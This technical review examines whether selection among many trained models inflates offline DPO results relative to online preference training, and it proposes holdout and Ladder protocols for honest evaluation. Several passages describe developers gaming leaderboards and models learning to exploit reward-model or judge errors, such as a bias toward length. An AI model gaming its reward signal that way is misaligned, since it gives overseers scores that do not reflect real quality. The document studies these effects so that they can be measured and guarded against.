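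A team can learn from prompts what users ask for, but someone still has to judge the answers. Votes already contain human preferences, so the team can put them straight into the DPO loss. Prompts alone are still useful because users repeat themselves. In the researchers' data, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Testing more variants also produces more data. The researchers increased the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4% by going from one variant to three.

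Developers can obtain this data openly. Under its October 2026 policy, Arena gives developers conversations from tests of their unreleased models "to help them improve their models". If a team ran DPO on votes about its own variants, submitted the resulting model and repeated the process each month, it would be doing online preference training with monthly updates.

### Snorkel's entry on AlpacaEval

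Snorkel AI's DPO model ranked second on AlpacaEval in January 2024, behind only GPT-4, whose responses were the baseline. According to Snorkel AI's *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we're not there anymore)* (2024), the team started with a Mistral model and prompts from UltraFeedback. The team used PairRM to make preference pairs from the model's own responses, as Meng and colleagues later did for their Instruct set-ups, but repeated the procedure during training.

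This is iterative DPO, so it counts as online preference training. Snorkel AI does not say how many models it scored on AlpacaEval before submitting one, so its account doesn't show how much selection contributed.

The team noticed that AlpacaEval's judge and PairRM both favoured long responses. Training therefore taught the model to write longer responses, which raised its AlpacaEval score. The judges' shared bias could have caused this without any tuning on the benchmark.

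Snorkel AI asked the leaderboard's maintainers to adjust scores for length. The adjustment lowered Snorkel's own score from 34.9 to 30.0, and by April its model was in 12th place, partly because newer models had overtaken it.

### How easily developers can game an automatic judge

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured how far repeated submission could raise scores under human and AI judging. He had three language models judge the same 4,676 Chatbot Arena battles, using five wordings of the instructions. He then estimated how many rating points a developer would gain by submitting 27 variants and reporting only the best, if the scores differed only through measurement error.

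| Method of judging | Median of 163 votes per model | Projected for 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 | 10 |
| One AI judge with one wording | 56 | 41 |
| Three AI judges with five wordings each | 32 | 7 |

The last column uses the median number of votes a model had at launch on the live leaderboard. More votes remove most of the luck from human voting, and the 10 points that remain are close to the rough calculation above. With a single AI judge, much of the error remains because the judge applies the same preferences to every battle. Averaging over judges and wordings cancels some of those preferences, and it raised agreement with human voters from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges scored responses from 1 to 5.

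The projected 41 points probably overstate what a developer could gain from luck on a leaderboard with a fixed judge. Messing's formula gives each variant its own random error from the judge and the wording. That makes sense if the developer can choose the judge, or if the variants differ in ways the judge happens to favor. But a fixed judge's preferences would affect identical copies equally, so submitting more copies would not exploit those preferences.

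AlpacaEval's maintainers responded to gaming by correcting for length. In July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*, Arena introduced its own automatic judging, AutoEvals, which rank models using reward models based on millions of users' preferences. AutoEvals are much faster than collecting votes, but a fixed reward model repeats its errors from one submission to the next. Developers who can test against it often could learn to exploit those errors, though fresh votes would reveal that they had.

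### Fresh votes as a test of a tuned model

The operators also defend heavy tuning itself. In a statement quoted by the news site The Decoder, they call it "a positive thing" if testing and data help models optimise for millions of people's preferences. If only new users' votes on the finished model count, the score is a valid measure of how much those users like its responses. The number of earlier attempts makes no difference, because luck in old votes can't affect new ones.

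Such a score can still mislead people about the model they will use. In April 2025, the operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the publicly downloadable version to the leaderboard. New votes on the customised model would have measured its appeal accurately without showing how good the downloadable version was. Arena now requires developers whose models appear on it shortly before public release to confirm in writing that the two versions are identical.

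SimPO is a better example of testing a model on fresh votes. Google's Gemma-2-9B model ranked 36th on Chatbot Arena, and the version that Meng and colleagues trained further with SimPO ranked 25th. They used only automatic metrics during development, so users' votes played no part in choosing the model. The result is good evidence that gains under automatic judges can carry over to human judges. If the earlier gains had been only luck on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, there would have been no reason to expect a higher rank on Chatbot Arena.

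The size of the improvement is harder to judge from ranks. Identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B finished five places apart, and the two versions of Aya-Vision-32B finished ten apart, so a rise of eleven places could reflect a modest difference in ratings. Users may also share some of the automatic judges' bias toward length and formatting. The comparison was with the original Gemma model, so it does not show whether equally well-tuned DPO would have done as well as SimPO.

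## Whether selection changes the gap between online and offline methods

Developers of online methods also train many models and publish the best one. This search therefore makes offline training look better by comparison only if it raises offline scores more than online ones, which is premise 5 of the argument. Testing that premise requires studies that report how thoroughly the researchers tuned each side. In the best-controlled of these studies, Tang and colleagues tuned the offline side more and still found that online training performed better.

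### A comparison with one loss and one judge

Tang and colleagues used T5, an older family of Google language models. Most of the models they trained had 770 million parameters, about a tenth as many as the models in the SimPO comparisons. They used four public preference datasets: summaries of forum posts, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and conversations from Chatbot Arena.

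For each dataset, they trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters on the original labels, then used it to relabel every pair. They called it the golden preference model because they treated its judgments as correct for the rest of the experiment. The offline runs trained directly on the relabelled pairs. The online runs used a smaller preference model, trained on the same pairs, to judge newly generated responses. Both used the IPO loss.

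The golden model also judged the results, comparing each trained model's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a strong fixed opponent. Tang and colleagues had trained that opponent online, with the golden model as the judge. The prompts came from the training data, so the study doesn't test how well either kind of training carries over to new prompts.

Some settings move a model much further from its reference than others, so Tang and colleagues plotted win rate against KL divergence from the reference and compared online and offline training at equal distances. Online training generally won more often at the same distance, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The lead was clearest for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. The comparison doesn't equalise computing, because online training also has to fit a preference model and generate responses.

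### One online configuration against eighteen offline ones

For the offline runs, Tang and colleagues varied the learning rate (three values), β (0.1, 0.5 and 1) and the training length (4,000 or 20,000 steps). They pooled the results, which come from 18 configurations if they ran every combination. The online runs used one configuration, with 4,000 steps, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and β at 0.1.

The offline peak in their plots is therefore the best of many runs, while the online peak comes from one configuration. Luck alone could raise the offline peak by up to about two points. A win rate on 2,048 prompts has a standard error of at most 1.1 points, and the best of 18 equally good configurations would score about 1.8 standard errors above their average. Any real differences between the configurations would raise the peak further.

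Comparing one online configuration with the best of 18 offline ones understates the gap between equally tuned methods. Suppose the online configuration peaks at 60%, while the offline ones average 48% and the best reaches 55%. The measured gap is then 5 points. If the researchers had also tried 17 other online configurations, the best of the 18 would have scored at least 60%, so the gap between the two best models would be at least 5 points.

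The gap between typical configurations could still be smaller than the plot suggests, because Tang and colleagues took the online configuration partly from earlier papers that had tuned it extensively on the summarisation task. One of those papers was about online preference optimisation. The online runs therefore benefited from selection feedback in earlier searches. In the example, if a typical online configuration peaks at only 50%, the gap between typical configurations is 2 points. The helpfulness results suggest that this earlier tuning does not fully explain the online lead, since nobody had tuned the configuration for that dataset and the lead there was among the clearest.

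The offline search may also have missed good settings. It covered only β values of 0.1 and above, but Gorbatovski and colleagues later found that IPO did best at 0.001 on a larger model. Because β mainly controls how far a model moves, comparing models at equal KL divergence reduces its effect but may not remove it.

The golden model evaluated every checkpoint on both curves, and a developer without such a model would not know where either peak was. Both kinds of training benefit from this, although offline training had more checkpoints to choose from. The offline runs also learned from the golden model's own labels, while the online runs learned from a smaller model trained to imitate those labels. The extra checkpoints and the direct labels both favour offline training, so the finding that online training did better is more convincing.

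### The same data in random order

Online training might do better simply because it covers a wider variety of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues took the saved pairs from an online run, which had reproduced that run when used in their original order, then shuffled them and trained new models on them offline. The shuffled dataset contained the same prompts, responses and verdicts as the online run, but the model no longer saw each response at the stage of training when it would have written it.

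Tang and colleagues also pooled several learning rates and values of β for these shuffled runs, but the results were little better than those of ordinary offline training and fell short of the online run. In this test, searching over configurations did not make up for training offline, even though the shuffled runs had every judgement that the online run had learned from.

On the Chatbot Arena data, however, shuffled training came close to online training. It also matched online training under a different loss, which trains the model to imitate the better of two responses. When Tang and colleagues increased the model size to 11 billion parameters, the gap between online and shuffled training narrowed considerably on two of three datasets, while the gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed more slowly. The order of the data may therefore matter less for large models than these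 experiments with small ones suggest.

A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the responses don't have to come from exactly the current model, but they seem to need to resemble what it already writes. Tang and colleagues made another dataset from the responses of a fully trained online model, which were much better than those in the original data, and labeled them with the golden model. Offline training on these pairs for 20,000 steps barely improved on the reference model, even after they tuned the learning rate. Pairs with one response from the reference model and one from an early stage of online training worked better.

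### What selection adds to PPO, GRPO and DPO

Tang and colleagues did not measure how much a search would have added to online training, but it could add a lot because some online methods have more settings that can be chosen badly. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) varied three settings for both DPO and GRPO, and up to five for PPO. GRPO and PPO are both online methods. GRPO compares each response with others to the same prompt, while PPO trains a second network to predict rewards.

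The paper lists the result of every run, so readers can work out how much selection added to each method. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to respond safely to harmful prompts and a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise forum posts. For each run, they report the largest increase in reward within a fixed range of KL divergence. The table shows the average of these figures, the highest, and the difference between the two.

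| Task | Method | Runs | Average run | Best run | Added by selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | GRPO | 13 | 2.03 | 2.12 | 0.09 |
| Safety | PPO | 13 | 1.62 | 2.08 | 0.46 |
| Safety | DPO | 18 | 1.25 | 1.69 | 0.44 |
| Summaries | GRPO | 15 | 0.247 | 0.282 | 0.035 |
| Summaries | PPO | 15 | 0.129 | 0.214 | 0.085 |
| Summaries | DPO | 18 | 0.156 | 0.218 | 0.062 |

The comparison with GRPO fits premise 5, since selection cut GRPO's lead over DPO from 0.77 to 0.43 on safety and from 0.091 to 0.064 on summaries. But selection added slightly more to PPO than to DPO on both tasks, which does not fit the premise. PPO's lead over DPO on safety grew from 0.37 to 0.39. On summaries, DPO was ahead of PPO on average, but the two were almost level after selection. The benefit of a search therefore seems to depend on how sensitive a method is to its settings, and PPO is about as sensitive as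 DPO even though it trains online.

DPO's five extra runs on the safety task hardly matter, since limiting it to 13 runs would lower its expected best score by only about 0.01. The range of settings matters more, because a narrow search around good settings produces few bad runs, and picking the best one then adds little. DPO's learning rates differed by up to a factor of ten, while GRPO's on the safety task ranged only from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁷. Some of GRPO's gain on summaries may also be noise, because five runs with the same listed settings scored between 0.249 and 0.277.

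DPO's best run on safety used the lowest learning rate and the lowest β tested, while its best run on summaries used the highest of each. In both cases, better settings may lie just outside the tested range, so the best scores may understate what DPO can achieve. The scoring probably also favours PPO and GRPO, because the reward model that scored the results appears to be the one they trained against.

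### Opposite results at two model sizes

Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, compared offline and online DPO while developing open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They tried many more settings for offline DPO than for online DPO. They tested 82 offline configurations starting from the previous version of the 8B model, 60 with the standard loss and 22 with a length-normalised one. For online DPO, they tried three learning rates starting from a newer 8B checkpoint and kept the other settings fixed.

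In the main length-normalised grid, the best of 16 offline configurations raised the average benchmark score by 5.5 points, while the average configuration raised it by at most 1.6, so selection added at least 3.9 points. The three online runs gained 4.4, 3.3 and 3.2 points, so selection added only 0.8. This difference supports premise 5 less strongly than it appears to, because it reflects the ranges of learning rates searched more than the methods themselves. The offline rates were up to a hundred times apart, and the lowest ones barely changed the model, while the online rates were within a factor of ten.

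Even this small online search decided which method came first. Offline DPO from the same checkpoint gained 3.7 points, less than the best online run but more than the other two. Because of a bug, the responses in these online runs came from the starting model instead of the current one, so the runs were not truly on-policy. The team later fixed the bug but kept the learning rate that had done best before the fix.

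The table shows this comparison and two later ones. Each row uses its own set of benchmarks, so scores in different rows are not comparable.

| Comparison | Before DPO | Offline | Online | Online lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, best of three online learning rates | 51.7 | 55.4 | 56.1 | 0.7 |
| 8B, later checkpoint, development benchmarks | 51.4 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 0.6 |
| 8B, later checkpoint, held-out benchmarks | 49.3 | 50.8 | 52.0 | 1.2 |
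| 70B | 54.0 | 56.1 | 55.5 | −0.6 |

The held-out benchmarks should be the best test because the team kept them separate from those used in development. The online lead is larger on the held-out benchmarks, but all of it comes from AGIEval, a collection of questions from human exams, on which online DPO scored 46.8% and offline DPO 39.4%. On the other five held-out benchmarks, both methods averaged 53.1%.

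At 70B, offline DPO scored 0.6 points higher than online DPO, but the online run used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and a β of 0.1, which suited the 8B model. On the previous generation's 70B model, the same settings had shortened the average response from 280 tokens to 160 and lowered the coding score from 60.5% to 44.3%. A lower learning rate with a higher β avoided the damage to coding and produced a better overall average. Poor online settings could therefore easily explain offline DPO's lead. For the released 70B model, the team halved the online learning rate and ran online DPO after offline DPO.

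The choice of benchmark could also change which method won. In the later 8B comparison, offline DPO scored 49.9% on AlpacaEval and online DPO scored 38.6%, although online DPO had the better overall average. On chat benchmarks at 70B, offline DPO led by 39.5% to 24.2%. Its responses there averaged 501 tokens, compared with 231 for online DPO, so a judge's preference for length may explain part of that lead. A team that tuned and reported only on chat benchmarks would have concluded that offline training was clearly better at both sizes.

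These comparisons also changed the training data and the judge. The offline pairs came from 24 models and were scored by a 235-billion-parameter judge. The online pairs came from the model in training and were scored by a 27-billion-parameter judge. The results are useful for choosing between the two complete recipes, but they can't isolate the effect of training online.

### The role of the reward model

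In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) also found that offline DPO outperformed online DPO. For the offline version, they had EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, write 64 responses to each prompt and scored them with an off-the-shelf reward model. They paired the best response, as the preferred one, with a rejected response that scored well below average. The online version used the same reward model but only 16 responses per prompt, to save computing. On seven Danish tests, offline DPO improved the average score by about 0.6 points within 200 steps and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score.

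They attribute this to a feedback loop in online training, in which the model learns to exploit the errors of an external reward model. Offline training avoids the loop because the reward model scores only one fixed set of responses. Such a loop can occur, and it is one reason win rates eventually fell in the experiments by Tang and colleagues. But online DPO with an external judge improved the Apertus models, so using an external judge is not enough to make online training fail.

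The Danish result has other possible explanations. The offline version had four times as many scored responses per prompt, and all of them came from the model about to be trained, so it already had much of the benefit of on-policy data. Danish may also be unusual. In the multilingual runs, pairs written by a different model raised the Danish score by 1.7 points, while the model's own pairs raised it by 1.1. The researchers call the online result "suggestive" because it covers one language and a reduced number of samples.

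In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) compared offline DPO with three rounds of iterative DPO on Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. They used the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size throughout to try to remove differences in tuning. As in the T5 experiments, a larger model supplied the true preferences. Iterative DPO performed better at both sizes.

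Online and offline methods may not be equally well tuned when they use the same settings. In the Apertus searches, the best learning rate was 10⁻⁶ for length-normalised offline DPO and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for online DPO, so a shared rate would have put at least one of them at a disadvantage.

The more important finding is that the separate preference model iterative DPO uses to label new responses judged generated responses more accurately than the offline DPO model did, even though both started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same pairs. The researchers conclude that this explicit preference model accounts for a substantial part of iterative DPO's advantage, and that on-policy sampling explains only part of it.

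They then used the preference model without generating any new responses. Ordinary DPO treats the preferred response as certain to win. Their method, DP3O, mixes in the preference model's estimated probability. If the label for a pair is 0.7, the loss becomes

$$-0.7\log\sigma(\beta\,\text{gap}) - 0.3\log\sigma(-\beta\,\text{gap}),$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(\beta\,\text{gap})$ is 0.7. With β at 0.1, that means a gap of about 8.5. DP3O performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less time to train.

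If an offline method can get part of the benefit of online training by learning from a preference model, then comparing plain DPO with an online method overstates how much fresh responses add.

### Responses that the dataset rarely contains

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for a lasting online advantage. The argument rests on coverage, which measures how well the responses in the training data represent those of the ideal model.

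In their analysis, each response has a list of numerical features, and $\mathbb{V}(\pi)$ is the covariance matrix of those features when model $\pi$ writes the responses. The coverage of the ideal model $\pi^*$ by $\pi$ is the smallest number $C$ for which

$$\mathbb{V}(\pi^*) \preceq C\,\mathbb{V}(\pi).$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means that the inequality holds for every combination of features. A large $C$ means that coverage is poor, i.e. the ideal model's responses vary in some way that the responses from $\pi$ almost never do.

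For example, suppose one feature records whether a response admits uncertainty. The ideal model does this half the time and the base model once in 1,000 responses. Two responses from the ideal model differ on this feature in half of all pairs, but two from the base model differ in only about one pair in 500. The feature's variance is 250 times as large for the ideal model, so $C$ is at least 250. Learning whether people like such admissions therefore takes about 250 times as many pairs from the base model as from the ideal model.

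Kim and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only from pairs sampled from the base model needs a number of comparisons proportional to $C/\varepsilon^2$ to reduce its error to $\varepsilon$. Here $C$ is the worst coverage by any model within a fixed distance of the ideal one. On-policy DPO needs a number proportional to $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 takes $100C$ comparisons offline and $2.3C$ on-policy, and an error of 0.01 takes $10{,}000C$ and $4.6C$.

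The on-policy method learns faster because its coverage improves as it trains. In the example, suppose the first round of training raises the share of responses that admit uncertainty from 0.1% to 5%. Nearly one in ten new pairs then differs on that feature, up from one in 500, so the model learns much more about it in the second round. That brings the model closer to the ideal model and improves the next batch again.

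The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the ideal model belongs to a simple family, in which the log of the ratio between the model's probability for a response and the base model's is linear in the response's features, apart from a constant for each prompt. The ideal model's responses must vary in every feature direction, and coverage must worsen in a regular way as a model moves away from the ideal one. Each round also needs enough comparisons to reach a coverage threshold, and each DPO update must minimize its loss exactly. The logarithmic rate presumably applies only while poor coverage is the main obstacle, because each noisy comparison carries limited information even with perfect coverage.

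The lower bound for offline learning is also a worst-case result. Kim and colleagues construct a base model that almost always gives one response and rarely gives any of the others. A public dataset written by several strong models may cover the ideal responses much better, and the bound then depends on that dataset's coverage. Kim and colleagues also show that a carefully designed choice of responses, made before training starts, can remove the dependence on coverage and reach the target in two rounds.

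This theory does not fully explain the results of Tang and colleagues. In the theory, people or an equally reliable judge label every new pair, so online training receives new preferences. In the T5 experiments, however, the online judge learned preferences only from the offline dataset. The experiment with responses from a fully trained online model is even harder to reconcile with the theory. Those responses should have covered the ideal model's responses well, but offline training on them hardly helped. The theory assumes that each update finds the best model for its data, and the actual training evidently did not do so.

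### Choosing among finished models does not fill the gap

Selection gives an offline team some feedback on responses missing from its dataset, because the judge sees whatever the finished models write. But choosing one of 48 models conveys at most 5.6 bits of information. Suppose the dataset leaves open 1,000 independent questions about people's preferences, such as whether they like admissions of uncertainty in medical answers, and each has two equally likely answers. The choice of model can give the team about as much information as the answers to five or six of these questions, while training directly on one reliable judgement per question could settle all 1,000.

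All 48 candidates were trained on the same pairs, and changing the learning rate or β adds no information about whether a response that never appeared in training is good. The team can choose a candidate that happens to write more of the good but rare responses, but cannot create one through extra judging if none does. A longer search may find one by chance, though the number of candidates needed to settle $m$ independent questions by selection alone grows as $2^m$.

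Choosing among responses is much more powerful than choosing among models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tested best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. With N up to 10,000, it gained 2.72 on the safety task, close to the theoretical maximum of 2.76 and well above DPO's best of 1.69. The base model therefore produces good responses, but rarely. Best-of-N can find them because it makes a separate choice for every prompt, each worth up to 13 bits, and uses a reward model to identify them. However, it must generate and score all N responses each time someone uses the model, which is impractical for most purposes.

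Selection among finished models is better at limiting an offline model's drift towards bad responses that the dataset does not contain, because the team can choose a model that stopped earlier or stayed closer to its reference. In the safety runs with the lowest β, DPO's best gain was 1.69 at the lowest learning rate and about 0.51 at the highest, so a team that chose badly would have lost most of the benefit of training. This gives premise 5 a plausible mechanism, since an offline developer may gain more by testing finished models when coverage is worse. Online training corrects some of this drift as it runs, although PPO's results show that it can still depend heavily on its settings.

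To improve coverage from round to round as Kim and colleagues describe, the team would have to use iterative DPO, which trains on judged responses from the chosen model.

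## How to measure and report the feedback used in selection

Readers can work out how much selection added to a published score only if the paper reports how many models the team tested and how each one scored. Preference-training papers could combine Jackson and colleagues' fixed hyperparameter ranges with Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's plots of expected best score against the number of policies tested, both of which come from offline reinforcement learning.

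### A protocol for preference-training papers

1. Before training, write down a range for every hyperparameter of every method, including the decoding temperature. Draw the same number of configurations at random for each method.
2. Set aside some prompts and a second judge that nobody uses during the search. The *Apertus 1.5* team did half of this by using different judges for its sweeps and its main comparisons.
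3. Count every model tested and every response judged. Keep training and selection separate, and note what data each judge learned from. A checkpoint counts as a model, so scoring four checkpoints from each of eight runs means testing 32 models.
4. For online and offline methods alike, plot the expected best score against the number of models tested, using the formula that Dodge and colleagues recommend.
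5. Choose one model per method, score it once on the reserved prompts with the reserved judge, and publish the result whatever it is.

*Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026), a paper on offline reinforcement learning, takes a stricter approach. It uses one configuration for each group of related tasks, because choosing one per dataset can be "overly optimistic" when developers cannot test policies. Preference-training teams can usually test their models, so a curve over several budgets is more useful to them than a single point.

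Suppose a team compares an offline method with an online one, training eight configurations of each and scoring them on 805 prompts. All the numbers in this example are invented. The offline models win 8, 14, 19, 23, 26, 29, 32 and 36% of comparisons, and the online models win 25, 26, 27, 28, 28, 29, 30 and 31%. The team's count of feedback looks like this:

| Invented example | Offline | Online |
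|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 8 | 8 |
| Responses judged for selection, by an outside model | 6,440 | 6,440 |
| Fresh pairs judged for training, by a reward model fitted to the dataset | 0 | 400,000 |

The online method used far more judgements, but the extra ones came from the reward model, whose labels contain no new preferences. Both methods received the same amount of outside feedback. Readers couldn't see this if a paper reported only the total number of judgements.

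| Models tested (invented scores) | Offline, expected best | Online, expected best | Online lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.4 | 28.0 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 28.4 | 29.1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 32.0 | 29.9 | −2.0 |
| 8 | 34.2 | 30.5 | −3.7 |

The online method is better for a team that can test one or two models, and the offline method looks better for one that can test four or more. A conventional paper would report only 36% against 31%.

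The team scores those two winners on the reserved prompts with the second judge and gets 31% for the offline model and 30% for the online one. The standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points if the two models' wins are independent, so a 1-point lead is within the noise. To find out why the lead shrank from 5 points to 1, the team could have the original judge score both models on the reserved prompts. If those scores were 34% and 30.5%, about 1.5 points of the original lead came from luck with the old prompts and 2.5 from the original judge's preferences, though this split is rough with only 805 prompts.

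### The reusable holdout

The protocol reveals selection bias after the search but does not limit it during the search. A team that plans several rounds can limit the bias by restricting what it learns from each test.

Dwork and colleagues designed the reusable holdout for this purpose. The analyst may use a training set freely but can query a second set, the holdout, only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For win rates, both sets have to consist of prompts, since the models must write fresh responses. The algorithm works as follows:

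1. The team sets a threshold, such as 4 points, and a budget, such as five corrections. The algorithm adds a little random noise to the threshold.
2. For each new model, the algorithm computes one win rate on the training prompts and another on the holdout prompts.
3. If the two differ by no more than the threshold, with some fresh noise added, it returns the training score.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score plus noise, takes one off the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.
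5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose a model's win rate is 31% on the training prompts and 29% on the holdout. The algorithm returns 31%, and the team learns only that the holdout score is close to that. If the next model's win rates are 38% and 30%, the algorithm returns something like 30.6%, and four corrections remain.

With a large enough holdout, every answer up to that point is very likely to be within a chosen tolerance of the truth, however the analyst picked the questions. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them need correcting. In the simulation where ordinary reuse had produced a false accuracy of 63%, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, and its reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the 10,000 attributes informative, the analyst still found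 a good classifier.

That simulation used looser settings than the proof requires. Under the proof's own constants, guaranteeing accuracy within 5 points for 48 models at 95% confidence, with only one correction allowed, would take about five million holdout prompts, far too many for a chat benchmark.

A team with 805 prompts in each set would also waste part of its budget. At a win rate of 30%, chance alone makes the two scores differ by more than 4 points about 8% of the time. A holdout that happened to be harder could trigger a correction for almost every model, because all the models answer the same prompts.

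The judge's general preferences are a bigger problem. They raise a model's win rate similarly on both sets, so the two scores agree and the algorithm returns an inflated score. Like the earlier bounds on selection bias, the guarantee applies only approximately to AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate.

### The Ladder

The Ladder mechanism, designed for machine-learning competitions (Blum and Hardt, 2015, *The Ladder*), needs no training score. The leaderboard keeps the best score released so far. If a new model beats that score by more than a fixed step, the leaderboard releases the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise it shows the best score again.

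If the step is 3 points and the best score so far is 30%, a new model that scores 32% leaves the displayed score at 30%, and its developer can't tell whether it scored 32% or 12%. A model that scores 34% raises the displayed score to 33%. The displayed score can rise by 3 points only about 33 times before it reaches 100%, so even thousands of submissions reveal a limited amount about the test prompts.

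Blum and Hardt proved that the displayed score stays close to the true score of the best model submitted, even if developers adapt to everything they see. The guarantee does not cover other models' scores. The error bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of test examples and grows slowly with the number of submissions. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) improved the cube root to a power of 0.4 by adding randomness, and showed that any further improvement would also beat the best known results for answering arbitrary adaptive questions. Both bounds are again worst-case. For 48 models and 805 prompts, the original proof gives a margin of about 34 points even with the best choice of step.

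A practical version automatically sets the step to one standard error of the difference between the new model and the previous best on the same examples. If exactly one of the two models wins on 21% of 805 prompts, the step is 1.6 points. Blum and Hardt call this test heuristic because it does not account for repeated testing or the developer's adaptive choices, but it worked well in their experiments. It stayed accurate under an attack that built a high score from random submissions. When they reran 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, it changed the ranks of only a few entries in the top ten.

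Like the reusable holdout, the Ladder cannot detect a judge's general preferences. It also protects less well when a benchmark releases several scores, as Allouah and Duchi showed, or when one developer holds several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the test data needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A paper that keeps a separate best score for each of nine methods has much the same problem as a developer with nine accounts.

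Both mechanisms also depend on someone withholding scores. Developers can run AlpacaEval's judge themselves as often as they like, so this would work only if the prompts were private or a team committed to using the mechanisms.

### Releasing only a pass or a fail

An even stricter rule is to release no scores. In *The Generic Holdout*, Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) propose a method that tells the analyst only whether each hypothesis passed a test on the holdout. They point out that the reusable holdout's budget runs out quickly when many candidates overfit the training data, since each of those candidates uses some of it.

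If the analyst tests at most $s$ hypotheses, stops after $k$ of them pass, and gives each test a false-positive rate of $p$, the chance of any false pass is at most $s^k p$. With 48 models and a stop after the first pass, testing each model at the 0.1% level keeps that chance below 5%. Nakkiran and Błasiok propose this procedure as an alternative to preregistration and suggest that journals could keep the holdout data. Chat benchmark operators could do the same with private prompts.

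Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, apply a similar rule to AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves. In each round, the agent proposes several changes and learns only which one, if any, their method has accepted. The method, REUSE, divides a 5% chance of error among all the comparisons that could arise under any sequence of decisions, so it demands stronger evidence as the search goes on. The smallest true improvement it can reliably detect is about

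$$\sqrt{\frac{2dL}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts, $d$ is the share of prompts on which the old and new models get different verdicts, and $L$ grows with the number of rounds, candidates and accepted changes. With 805 prompts, a $d$ of 21% and 16 candidates per round, a model has to be 6.4 points better to pass reliably in the first round. In the third round, after two accepted changes, it has to be 9.4 points better. Many published gaps between offline methods are smaller than that, so the rule would reject many real improvements.

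Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a classification task, with 200 rounds of up to eight changes each and 2,000 evaluation examples. Over 30 runs, a simple rule that accepted the best-scoring change let through 75 false improvements, nearly 20% of the changes it accepted, while REUSE let through none. Both rules ended with a true gain of about 7.0 points, and the simple rule overstated its final gain by only 0.4 points. REUSE therefore produced a more reliable record of which changes helped, but not a better final model. That record would matter for a paper like *RainbowPO*, which makes a separate claim about each component of its method.

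### An experiment that would settle premise 5

These safeguards make individual scores more trustworthy, but testing whether selection helps offline training more than online training also requires comparing the two with the same data, judge and opportunity to search.

Both arms would start from the same fine-tuned model and preference dataset and use the same loss. The offline arm would train on the dataset, and the online arm would train on its own responses, labelled by a reward model fitted to that dataset, so neither arm would receive new preferences during training. Each arm would get 48 configurations, drawn at random from the same wide ranges of learning rate and β. The researchers would first run a pilot on other data to check that neither arm's best settings lay at the edge of a range. One judge would score all 96 finished models on a set of search prompts. Then new judges, including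 people if possible, would score all the models on new prompts.

The researchers could then simulate a search of any size $b$ from 1 to 48. They would draw $b$ models from one arm, select the one that the search judge scored highest, and record its score twice: on the search prompts with the search judge, which is what a paper would publish, and on the new prompts with the fresh judges. Repeating this many times and averaging gives two curves for each arm. If $G(b)$ is the online lead at budget $b$, the quantity that matters is

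$$G(1) - G(b),$$

the amount by which selection narrows the lead. It equals what selection adds to offline training minus what it adds to online training, so premise 5 holds if it is positive.

| Online lead in published scores | Online lead with fresh judges and prompts | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Narrows | Narrows about as much | Premise 5 is true, and the offline gain is real |
| Narrows | Does not narrow | Premise 5 is true only of published scores, which flatter offline methods |
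| Stays the same or widens | Stays the same or widens | Premise 5 is false |

Only the middle row would show inflation in the strict sense. In the top row, offline methods really do catch up when a team tests many models. The published comparison there misleads only readers who can't test as many or who think offline training needs no such feedback.

The researchers should decide in advance how much narrowing would be meaningful, for example 2 points at a budget of 16. If true win rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, one experiment of this size would measure the narrowing with a standard error of up to about 1.5 points. Repeating the experiment on four combinations of model and dataset would halve that error. The experiment should also include more than one online method, because selection added far more to PPO than to GRPO in the runs by Monteiro Paes and colleagues.

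Part of this design has a precedent in protein structure prediction. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) gave online and offline DPO the same number of calls to a scoring function. On the protein shown, the two methods performed about equally with 100 calls. With 1,000 calls, online DPO reached an average structural similarity of 0.71 out of 1, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. The experiment does not test premise 5, because it varied the amount of training feedback and the paper left a controlled study of hyperparameters to future work.

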